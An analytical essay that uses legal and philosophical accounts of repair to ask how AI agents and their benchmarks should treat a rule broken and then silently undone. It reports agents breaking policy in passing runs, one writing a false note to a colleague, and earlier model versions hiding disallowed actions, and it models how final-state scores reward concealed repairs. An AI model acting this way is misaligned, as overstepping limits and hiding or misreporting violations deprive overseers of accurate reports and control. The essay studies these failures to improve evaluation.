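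This rule, which sounds pedantic because one €50 note is as good as another, settles only one part of the offence. The CPS's *Theft Act Offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that an intention to repay may still affect whether the taking was dishonest. In *R v Feely* (1973), the trial judge had told the jury that an intention to repay was no defence. The appeal succeeded because, according to Casebriefs' *Regina v. Feely*, the jury should have decided whether the defendant had acted dishonestly.

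Monaghan (2022), in *Answers to Exam questions*, applies the same reasoning to a man called Richard, who borrows his flatmate's car for the weekend without asking. He also uses £10 of credit on the flatmate's phone. On Sunday he returns both, fills the tank and leaves a £10 note. Richard probably never intended to deprive his flatmate of the car permanently, because he meant to bring it back. He did intend to deprive him of the petrol he burned, and putting different petrol in the tank does not change that. The same goes for the phone credit. (If Richard honestly believed that his flatmate would have agreed, he was not dishonest and has stolen nothing.)

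Someone who returns the same object can still be liable. The prosecutors' guidance gives the example of someone who borrows a season ticket and returns it after most of the matches have been played. Because the owner has lost most of the ticket's benefit, a court can treat the borrowing as equivalent to keeping it.

In both English and Austrian law, a plan to repay is not in itself a defence. In its 1985 ruling on criminal damage, the OGH noted that being willing and able to pay for the damage does not remove the intent that the offence requires. The outcomes can differ because in Austria someone who has actually repaid can escape punishment. In England, the theft is complete when the thief takes the money with the required state of mind, and repaying it later can affect only what follows. Prosecutors there do treat financial loss as one factor in deciding whether to bring a case.

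Each approach has a drawback. Section 167 does not exclude someone who planned all along to repay, so a thief who expects to stay undetected can take interest-free loans from the till. Under the English rule, a thief who regrets the theft has less reason to return the money.

Little of the English law on theft would apply to an agent that copies a confidential file and then deletes the copy, because confidential information is not property under the Theft Act. A prosecutor would have to use the computer misuse laws instead.

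### A privileged document recalled from the other side

In American litigation, a prompt repair can preserve a legal right even though it cannot restore secrecy. Attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of evidence, but a party that discloses one may waive the privilege. Lawsuits can involve millions of documents, and checking each one for privileged material is expensive, so Congress added Rule 502 to the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2008.

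A law firm's guide, Phillips, Hunt & Walker's *Fed. R. Evid. 502*, sets out the conditions in plain terms. Under Rule 502(b), a disclosure in a federal proceeding does not waive the privilege if:

- the disclosure was inadvertent
- the holder of the privilege had taken reasonable steps to prevent it
- the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

Suppose a company's lawyers mistakenly send the other side a memo on the weaknesses of the company's case. They notice an hour later and demand it back. If they meet all three conditions, the memo is still privileged, even if the opposing lawyers have read every page, and the company can stop them from using it as evidence.

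A company that quickly asks for a privileged memo back may still lose the privilege if it had no procedure for spotting privileged documents. If it disclosed the memo intentionally, the waiver may also extend to undisclosed documents on the same subject that the court should, in fairness, consider together with the memo.

A U.S. Senate report (2008) stresses that the rule changes the consequences of a mistaken disclosure but not which documents are privileged. The disclosure is still a mistake, and the client may have good reason to complain about the lawyers who made it.

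### A nap in an empty house

The legal rules determine who pays or goes to prison, not whether a moral wrong remains after repair. Philosophers have tried to isolate the moral question with cases in which there is nothing left to repair.

Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher, imagines a stranger who enters someone's house while the owner is out. The stranger does not damage the lock. He naps in the owner's bed, on sheets he brought, and leaves everything as he found it. The owner loses nothing and never finds out.

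Ripstein argues that the stranger still wronged the owner by using her house without her permission, regardless of how it looks afterwards. She has the right to decide who uses it and for what purpose, and he made that decision for her.

When the nap ends, the house is exactly as it would have been otherwise, so restoration is already complete. If he is right that a wrong remains, restoring the prior state cannot remove it. The same would then be true of other cases where someone uses another person's property without permission and puts everything back.

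An agent could do something similar with a computer. Suppose it needs more processing power for a calculation, finds another department's server standing idle overnight, and uses it without asking. By morning it has removed all its files. Apart from a little electricity, the other department has lost nothing. Its manager might still object that nobody asked. (The OpenAI agent that read files on Australia's Medicare portal is a less clean example, because it came away with data.)

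### Paying for a crossed boundary

Robert Nozick considered what would follow if people could cross such boundaries as long as they paid for the damage. In Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, first published in 1974, compensation is full if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. If U is how well off the victim is, A is the act and c is the compensation, the condition is:

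U(with A and c) ≥ U(without A or c)

In the nap case, the owner is exactly as well off as she would have been without the intruder, so the condition is met when c is zero. If full compensation were enough to make crossing a boundary permissible, the stranger could sleep in her bed as often as he liked without paying, which is an odd result.

Nozick did not think full compensation was enough in general, partly because of the fear that would remain. If the law allowed people to break each other's arms for a suitable fee, everyone would live in fear of it, including people whose arms were never broken. No single attacker would have to pay for that fear, because none would have caused it alone.

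His other main reason is that paying afterwards takes away the owner's chance to bargain over the price. Suppose the agent's operator saves €300 by using the idle server, and the other department's only cost is €2 of electricity, so full compensation is €2. Had the operator asked first, the department could have demanded €100 or refused. By acting first and paying later, the operator keeps €298 of the €300 saving.

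The argument from price explains the wrong of a single secret nap better than the argument from fear does. A nap that nobody discovers frightens nobody, but it still deprives the owner of the chance to say no. The argument from price has less force where the parties could not have bargained in advance, as when a driver accidentally hits a stranger's fence.

### When breaking the rule was right

Suppose the stranger had broken into the house to phone for an ambulance. Most people would say that he did the right thing but should still pay for the window. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. A person infringes a right by doing something the right-holder has a claim against, and violates it if doing so was also impermissible. The caller infringed the owner's right without violating it, while the napper did both.

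Whether an agent acted wrongly is a separate question from what it owes afterward. Suppose a company tells an agent never to delete shared files. The agent finds a file that is spreading malware to other computers, has no time to ask anyone, and deletes it. A technician restores a clean copy an hour later. The agent may have been right to delete the file, but the company still had a claim against the deletion, so the agent should at least report what it did, and somebody should restore the file.

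Thomson's distinction between violation and infringement depends on what the agent had reason to do when it acted. If the agent deletes a harmless file for no good reason, restoring the file cannot turn the violation into a mere infringement.

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that a person can have reason for regret even after making the right choice. Suppose a woman breaks a promise to meet a friend because she stops to help at an accident. She chose correctly, yet she may reasonably regret letting her friend down and feel that she owes him an explanation. Williams compared this with a conflict between two beliefs. Discovering that one belief is false leaves her no reason to hold it, but deciding to help at the accident does not show that she never had an obligation to her friend.

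The woman owes her friend an explanation, and that duty seems to depend on the promise, not on how she feels. Her regret may be only a sign of good character, but that would not account for this duty. The regret alone would not prove that any obligation survived, since we may want people to feel bad about broken promises because those who do will keep more of them.

### "There is nothing to complain of"

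Defenders of a harm-based view reject Ripstein's conclusion. They argue that rights protect people's interests, and that a complaint should identify an interest that someone has damaged. Because the nap caused no damage, risk or distress, they think the owner has nothing that needs to be put right.

As Edwards points out in *Harm Principles*, philosophers who argue about "the harm principle" are often arguing about different principles, and many objections affect only some of them. One version allows a prohibition only if each act it forbids does harm, while another allows it if the prohibition as a whole prevents harm. Under the second version, a law against entering other people's houses is easy to defend, because without it people would have to guard their homes. The harm theorist can therefore say that the napper broke a good law and still deny that he wronged the owner that afternoon.

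Distress is harder for the harm theorist to explain. If the owner finds out, she will probably be upset, and this counts as a harm. But then the harm comes from the discovery, so the intruder should keep quiet to spare her. This seems to reverse the explanation. She is upset because she believes he had no business being there, so her distress depends on a complaint she had before she found out. The harm theorist can correctly answer that people are sometimes upset by things that do not wrong them, but applying that answer here implies that the owner is mistaken about who may sleep in her bed.

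The larger difficulty with applying the harm-based reply to agents is risk. Return to the agent that deleted a signed contract at 10:00 and restored it at 10:05. Suppose there was a 2% chance that the backup would fail, and that losing the contract would have cost the company €100,000. These figures are illustrative. If p is the chance of failure and L is the loss, the expected loss at the moment of deletion was:

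p × L = 0.02 × €100,000 = €2,000

The company lost nothing, but for five minutes the agent exposed it to a risk it had forbidden. Whether that was a harm depends on whether risk counts or only outcomes do. Restoring the contract ended the risk but could not change the fact that the company had borne it. If the agent does the same thing 100 times, and each backup has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one restoration fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

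One could argue that a risk that came to nothing is not a harm, because it left the company no worse off. A harm theorist who accepts this loses a useful ground for criticising reckless agents. If the theorist instead counts risk as a harm, most agent violations that end well still leave something to complain about. Only an agent that had checked the backup and knew that nobody would need the file would come close to the nap example.

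Austrian law has a separate rule for certain environmental offences, set out in JUSLINE's *§ 183b StGB Tätige Reue*. The rule treats creating the danger as the offence, but a person escapes punishment by voluntarily removing the danger or pollution before the authorities learn of his or her guilt. This exemption does not apply if a person, animals or plants have already suffered harm. Someone who leaves leaking barrels by a river and collects them that night can benefit from the rule, but not if fish have already died.

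### Does the repair have to include an apology?

In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm asks whether compensation alone can right a wrong, and separates the loss a wrongdoer causes from the wrong itself. If someone steals a bicycle, a new bicycle replaces the loss. But replacement alone treats the theft like a loss that involved no crime.

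She compares two examples of repair. In the first, members of the Bullingdon Club, a student dining society, reportedly wrecked restaurants after their annual dinners and paid generously for the damage. They did this for years, so the payments can hardly have expressed regret. In the second, a child breaks an antique gramophone that she knew she should not play with, and offers the owner her whole collection of seashells. The shells are worth far less than the damage, but most people would see the offer as a sincere attempt to put things right.

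On Hayenhjelm's view, the members of the club repaired the harm, while the child repaired the wrong. A wrongful act conveys that it is acceptable to treat the victim in this way, and the repair has to replace that message with a different one. She takes five elements of an apology from the philosopher Kathleen Gill: admitting that the incident happened, admitting that it was inappropriate, accepting responsibility, expressing regret, and expressing an intention not to do it again. Compensation that conveys these things needs no separate verbal apology, but compensation that does not convey them leaves the wrong in place, even if the wrongdoer also says sorry.

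Silent repair falls far short of this standard. Hayenhjelm notes that even unapologetic compensation admits that something happened and accepts some responsibility for it, since otherwise there would be nothing to compensate. The club at least handed over the money in person. Lena admits nothing when she puts €500 back in the till before anyone arrives. She may be deeply sorry, but her employer cannot know that.

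One could object that Hayenhjelm's account makes too much depend on expression. A thief who secretly returns the money and never steals again seems to have done more to correct the wrong than one who makes a moving apology and steals again within a month. Hayenhjelm could reply that the second thief was insincere. That is probably right, but then the message matters mainly as evidence of what the wrongdoer will do next.

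Hayenhjelm also argues that a promise to compensate cannot make it permissible to expose people to danger. In her view, compensation can right a wrong only if the wrongdoer regrets the act and intends not to repeat it, and nobody can sincerely offer that in advance. A company that tells its customers "our agent may delete your files, but we will always pay" offers the same terms as the dining club. She also separates the wrong of exposing people to an unjustified risk from the wrong of harming the few for whom it goes badly. If an agent unjustifiably risks the files of 100 customers and loses those of two, paying the two does not right the wrong it did to the other 98.

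### What applies to an agent and what applies to its operator

People disagree about whether an AI agent can be blamed for anything or can feel remorse, but several of the ideas above do not depend on the answer.

Software cannot be tried, so the Austrian rule applies only if a person behind the agent has committed one of the listed offences. If an employee tells an agent to destroy a rival's data and then has it restored, section 167 could lift the employee's liability. If nobody intended the deletion, there is usually no such offence, and so no liability to lift. Under the OGH's view that repentance needs no change of heart, it would not matter whether the agent that carried out the repair was sorry. It is less clear whether a backup system that restores files automatically, without the employee's knowledge, would count as the employee's own voluntary repair. A ruling published by JUSLINE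 requires an active readiness to make good the damage already done, not just a willingness to prevent more, so an operator who only blocks the agent from deleting anything else would not qualify.

Rule 502(b) likewise concerns the holder of the privilege and, in practice, its lawyers. If a law firm's agent sends out a privileged memo, a court would have to consider what precautions people had taken and how quickly they acted once they knew of the disclosure. A quick response by the agent helps only if the agent also alerts someone who can demand the memo back. It is an open question whether a disclosure counts as inadvertent when the agent, and no person, chose to send the memo.

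Ripstein and Thomson both start from the owner of the house or file, whose claim is the same whatever the intruder feels. But a claim has to be against someone. A tree that falls through the owner's roof damages her house without infringing her rights, because a tree has no duties. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent is more like the tree or a human intruder. Either way, the owner has a claim against the operator, who sent the agent out and could have restricted where it went.

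Regret is the part of Williams's account that is hardest to apply to an AI agent. If an agent has no feelings, it cannot regret a justified breach, although its operator can. The practical side of his point still applies, because an agent that breaks an instruction for a good reason can treat the instruction as having mattered by reporting the breach and following the instruction again afterwards.

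Parts of Hayenhjelm's account apply to the agent and parts to its operator. A language model can easily write a message containing all five of Gill's elements of an apology. The first two, that the incident happened and that it was inappropriate, are useful even if the model doesn't mean them, since the owner can check them against the logs. Regret is the disputed element. The intention not to repeat the act means little if the next copy of the model starts with no memory of the incident. A change someone has made to the agent's permissions or instructions is better evidence. Anything the agent offers as compensation belongs to its operator, who bears the cost.

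The operator can supply most of what the repair leaves out. Hayenhjelm allows that a government can compensate people for wrongs committed by an earlier one, and an operator can do the same for wrongs committed by its agent. It can admit what happened, pay for the loss and restrict the agent so that it cannot easily happen again. The operator can do none of this if the agent repairs the damage silently and the operator never finds out.

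## How tests of AI agents score a run that breaks a rule and repairs it

Companies often choose an agent by its test scores, and developers use similar scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each run, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score for a repaired violation can therefore affect what an agent learns to do after breaking a rule.

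### Scoring the final state

τ²-bench is a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A language model plays the customer, while the agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. As Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, explain, τ²-bench gives each run a reward of 1 or 0. It compares the final database and the agent's final communication with answers that people prepared in advance.

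Final-state scoring works like an end-state rule. Suppose a shop's agent changes a customer's address without the confirmation the policy requires, notices its mistake and changes the address back. The database is now the same as before, so the run can still earn a reward of 1.

A run can still fail final-state scoring after the agent repairs its mistake. If an airline's agent cancels the wrong flight and then books the same seat again, the database will probably contain a cancelled reservation and a new one. The run would then fail, even though the customer can still travel.

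### Violations inside successful runs

Two studies from 2026 looked for violations in runs that had passed this kind of test. Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, a program that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules and check the whole run against them.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped a customer who had seven flight reservations and suspected that some were mistakes. The agent cancelled the two she chose, and τ²-bench gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, for three kinds of fault:

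- In four messages, the agent wrote to the customer and used a tool at the same time, which its instructions forbade.
- It made subjective comments, such as telling her that her itinerary "now makes more sense".
- It did not look up the reservations again to check that the cancellations had worked.

Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Most of the violations were minor. Across all the Claude runs, including the failed ones, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. Some of the others are debatable. AgentPex flagged the agent for not looking up the reservations again because its predicted plan for the task included that step, but the airline's policy may not have required it. Another model, o4-mini, committed a more serious violation in seven instances by changing an account without verifying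 the customer's identity.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested newer models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes the benchmark but fails at least one of six further checks. These cover whether the agent:

- followed the policy
- described the policy correctly
- reported data correctly
- did what it said it had done
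- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions.

If U is the benchmark's own score and I₁ to I₆ are the six checks, each either 0 or 1, the stricter score is:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

A single failed check therefore reduces the score to 0.

| Model | Domain | Passed the benchmark | Also passed all six checks | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
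| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking's value in the last column is calculated from the rounded success rates. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 ranks above Kimi-K2-Thinking under the benchmark's own score but below it under the stricter one.

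GPT-5 was the judge for most of these checks, including those on its own runs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs it had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 95% of them. This is good evidence that the flagged violations were real, but it does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

In one of GPT-5's runs, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked her up and found that her membership was "regular". It then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run passed because the agent made the expected lookup and did not change the database. In a real company, the colleague might have believed the note and paid her compensation she was not entitled to.

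### The missing test of repaired violations

Most of the violations in these two studies are skipped steps, false statements or breaches of procedure, rather than cases where an agent broke a rule and then restored the prior state. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues read, false statements about policy or data made up about 35% of GPT-5's errors, 55% of Mistral-Large-3's and 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's. The studies show that final-state scoring misses many violations, but they do not measure how often it misses ones that the agent repaired.

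AgentPex comes closest to grading repairs. For rules about the order of steps, it rates a violation as severe if the forbidden action succeeded, moderate if the agent attempted the action and corrected it, and minor if something stopped the action beforehand. One severe violation lowers the score about as much as a few moderate ones. For rules about the agent's messages and behaviour, a violation is severe if it affects the final state, and usually moderate or minor if the final state is still right.

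AgentPex therefore penalizes a corrected violation, but less than an uncorrected one. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many violations were corrected. "Corrected" could also describe an agent that retries a failed action properly rather than one that undoes a successful action. Tests of exact reversion, such as OpenAI's, measure whether an agent can undo its changes, but they do not establish how to score the violation that made undoing them necessary.

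A useful test would give an agent a tempting but forbidden shortcut whose effects it could reverse. It would record separately whether the agent took the shortcut, whether it restored the prior state and whether it told the user. None of the studies discussed in this section records all three separately.

### When the final state does reveal a violation

Final-state scoring is more defensible than these studies suggest, because many violations leave damage in the database. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a program that checks each action an agent proposes against the written policy and blocks forbidden ones. They ran the openly available model gemma-4-26B on τ²-bench with and without the program.

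On the airline tasks, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke a rule without the gate, compared with 2.6% with it. The gate also seems to have raised the agent's success rate, from 39.2% to 47.6%, though this difference could be due to chance. The rise was clearer when the agent had to succeed in several attempts at the same task. For example, the estimated chance of passing three times out of three rose from 23% to 37%.

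Yu and colleagues explain that airline violations, such as cancelling an ineligible flight, usually corrupt the final database. The benchmark already counts such a run as a failure. If the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent has another chance to handle the request properly.

Even so, some runs that broke a rule passed. The number depends on how strictly one reads the rule that a customer must confirm each change. The last row below is calculated from the reported percentages.

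| Runs without the gate | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 456 |
| Passed | 98 | 239 |
| Passed with a violation, if every change needs its own confirmation | 17 | 52 |
| Passed with a violation, if one "yes" can cover several announced changes | 9 | 24 |

On the stricter reading, 17% of the airline passes and 22% of the retail passes contained a violation, compared with 9% and 10% on the looser reading. With the gate, the ordinary success rate in retail fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

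The airline results support final-state scoring only for damage that remains when the run ends. An agent that restores the database before then removes the evidence this scoring relies on. But some tasks give agents little chance to do so. The retail policy allows only one modification per order, so an agent that modifies an order wrongly may be unable to change it back.

### Scoring the whole run

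Other tests mark a run as unsafe after a single violation, whatever the final state. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave agents harmful requests and measured the "unsafe action rate", the share of runs in which an agent carried out at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. Actions that a guard blocks beforehand do not count.

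One study tested whether instructions written for harmless tasks also make agents more likely to act on harmful requests. Of 151 runs that were safe without such instructions, 50 became unsafe when the agent had them. In 24 of those 50, the run counted as unsafe even though the agent never completed the harmful task, so a test that checked only for completion would have missed them. In one example, an agent asked to microwave a mobile phone put the phone inside and switched the microwave on. Switching it off again would not make the run safe under this measure.

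*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to records of 596 runs, most of them synthetic. One risky step is enough to make a run unsafe, and annotators label the step by what the agent did wrong there, not by what happened afterwards. In one record, a user approves cancelling a meeting but then tells the agent not to, and the agent cancels it anyway. Creating the meeting again would not change the label on that step. HINTBench tests whether a model can spot such steps in a finished record, and Wang and colleagues say that it does not test whether an agent can recover during a live run.

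These tests treat "no unsafe action" as a safety property, which one bad event breaks for good. They are better than final-state scoring at recording violations, but they have drawbacks of their own:

- **Errors by the judge.** Someone or something has to find the violation. On HINTBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, but only 36 at locating the risky steps and naming the exact type of error. Comparing two databases is much more reliable.
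- **No reason to repair.** Once a run is unsafe, the agent cannot improve its mark by putting things right.
- **No reason to stop.** If the mark is simply safe or unsafe, a second violation costs nothing either.

Counting violations separately would solve the last problem but can make a repair score worse than leaving the mistake in place. If the shop's agent changes an address and then changes it back, both times without confirmation, it has broken the rule twice on the stricter reading of the retail policy. An agent that left the wrong address in place would have broken it once. The agent can avoid the second violation by asking the customer before changing the address back, which also tells the customer about the first change.

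### How large should the penalty be?

A simple calculation shows how a score can encourage or discourage repair. Let D(s) be the damage in state s, and suppose the scorer charges the agent for every increase in damage and pays it back for every decrease. Over a run from s₀ to sₙ, the total charge is:

[D(s₁) − D(s₀)] + [D(s₂) − D(s₁)] + … + [D(sₙ) − D(sₙ₋₁)] = D(sₙ) − D(s₀)

The states in between cancel out of the total, so if the agent finishes in the state it started from, the total is zero, however much damage it did on the way.

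Suppose an agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule, perhaps because this lets it finish the task sooner, and keeps those points after repairing the damage. It loses no points for making the repair. An agent that obeys the rule gets 0. The table compares four ways of scoring the violation, using illustrative figures.

| Scoring rule | Obeys the rule | Breaks it and repairs | Breaks it and does not repair |
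|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 12, refunded after repair | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Fixed penalty of 12 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Fixed penalty of 12, credit of 1 for repair | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Fixed penalty of 12, credit of 3 for repair | 0 | 1 | −2 |

With a full refund, the best strategy is to break the rule and repair the damage. The fixed penalty makes obeying the best choice, but an agent that has already broken the rule gains nothing by repairing the damage. A credit of 1 produces the ranking most people would want, in which obeying scores highest, breaking the rule and repairing the damage comes second, and leaving the damage unrepaired comes last. A credit of 3 is too high, because breaking the rule and repairing the damage then scores better than obeying.

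More generally, let g be the gain from the violation, f the fixed penalty, c the credit and k the cost of making the repair. Repair beats neglect if c is greater than k, and compliance beats both if g is less than f and c − k is less than f − g. The credit therefore has to satisfy:

k < c < f − g + k

In the table, k is 0 and f − g is 2, so any credit between 0 and 2 works.

A developer rarely knows g in advance. If a shortcut turns out to be worth 11.5 points instead of 10, a credit of 1 leaves the agent with a net gain of 0.5 from the violation. A larger penalty gives more room for error, but a very large one may lead an agent to refuse useful work whenever it is unsure whether a rule applies.

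The stricter score used by Cao and colleagues gives 0 to any run with a violation, whether or not the agent repaired it. They acknowledge that this treats all violations as equally serious and suggest weighting them by risk. A weighted score could also reduce the penalty for repaired violations, as long as it never removed the penalty entirely.

### Silent repair

The calculation so far assumes that the scorer sees every violation. A silent repair makes a violation less likely to be noticed, because it removes the damage that would have prompted someone to look.

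Let q be the chance that the scorer detects a violation. With a fixed penalty of 12 and a gain of 10, the expected score is:

10 − 12q

Breaking the rule raises the expected score whenever q, the chance of detection, is below 10/12, or about 83%. If damage left in place is always detected but a silent repair is detected only 30% of the time, an agent that repairs silently can expect 10 − (0.3 × 12) = 6.4 points. An agent that makes the same repair and reports it scores lower, at 10 − 12 + 1 = −1, because it receives the full penalty and a credit of only 1.

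If a test removes the penalty for repaired violations but checks only the final state, an agent that hides the damage well also avoids the penalty, because the scorer cannot distinguish hiding from repair. Reporting the violation does not raise the agent's score and may lead to questions or tighter restrictions. An agent trained on such a score could learn that a violation matters only if it is visible at the end of the run.

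A developer can check complete logs, which raises q, the chance of detecting a violation, or give the credit only for repairs that the agent reports. Restricting the credit is not enough on its own here, because reporting still scores −1, far below the expected 6.4 for a silent repair. The developer could also set a higher penalty for violations that the agent did not report. With a 40-point penalty, the expected score for a silent repair falls to 10 − (0.3 × 40) = −2, which is lower than the −1 for reporting. However, an agent that never noticed its violation would face the same penalty as one that concealed it.

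Existing tests cover silent repair only indirectly. τ²-bench checks whether the agent gave the customer the expected information, but that information is listed in advance and is unlikely to include a violation that the agent might commit and reverse. Cao and colleagues have an error category for actions an agent took but did not mention, which could include a silent repair. Their published examples of mismatches between words and actions mostly show the opposite, an agent that agreed to do something and then did not do it.

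AI agents sometimes conceal violations, though rarely in the available figures. Anthropic reports that in under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to recognise as disallowed and then tried to hide them. It reports finding no clear case in the final version. These figures cover only the cases Anthropic detected, and they do not show that the scores used in training caused the behaviour.

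### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Its 2025 versions tell models to limit the side effects of their actions, to prefer effects that are easy to reverse, and to tell the user about them. Under this guidance, models should consider reversibility before acting, and should tell the user about side effects even when they can be reversed.

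Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is when waiting for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Claude should also be honest about its mistakes. If it discovers that it has behaved in a way its overseers would not approve, it should stop and address the problem. The constitution lists reporting such behaviour as a separate duty, even when nobody asks.

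Anthropic also urged the organisations testing Mythos Preview not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. This is sensible advice for limiting damage, but it does not help an operator discover violations that the model has already reversed.

Written guidance and training scores can conflict. A developer might tell a model to report its mistakes but train it with a score that checks only the final state. A run in which the model repairs a violation and reports it would then score no higher than one in which it makes the same repair without reporting it. If the score also rewards speed and writing the report takes extra time, the run with the report would score lower.
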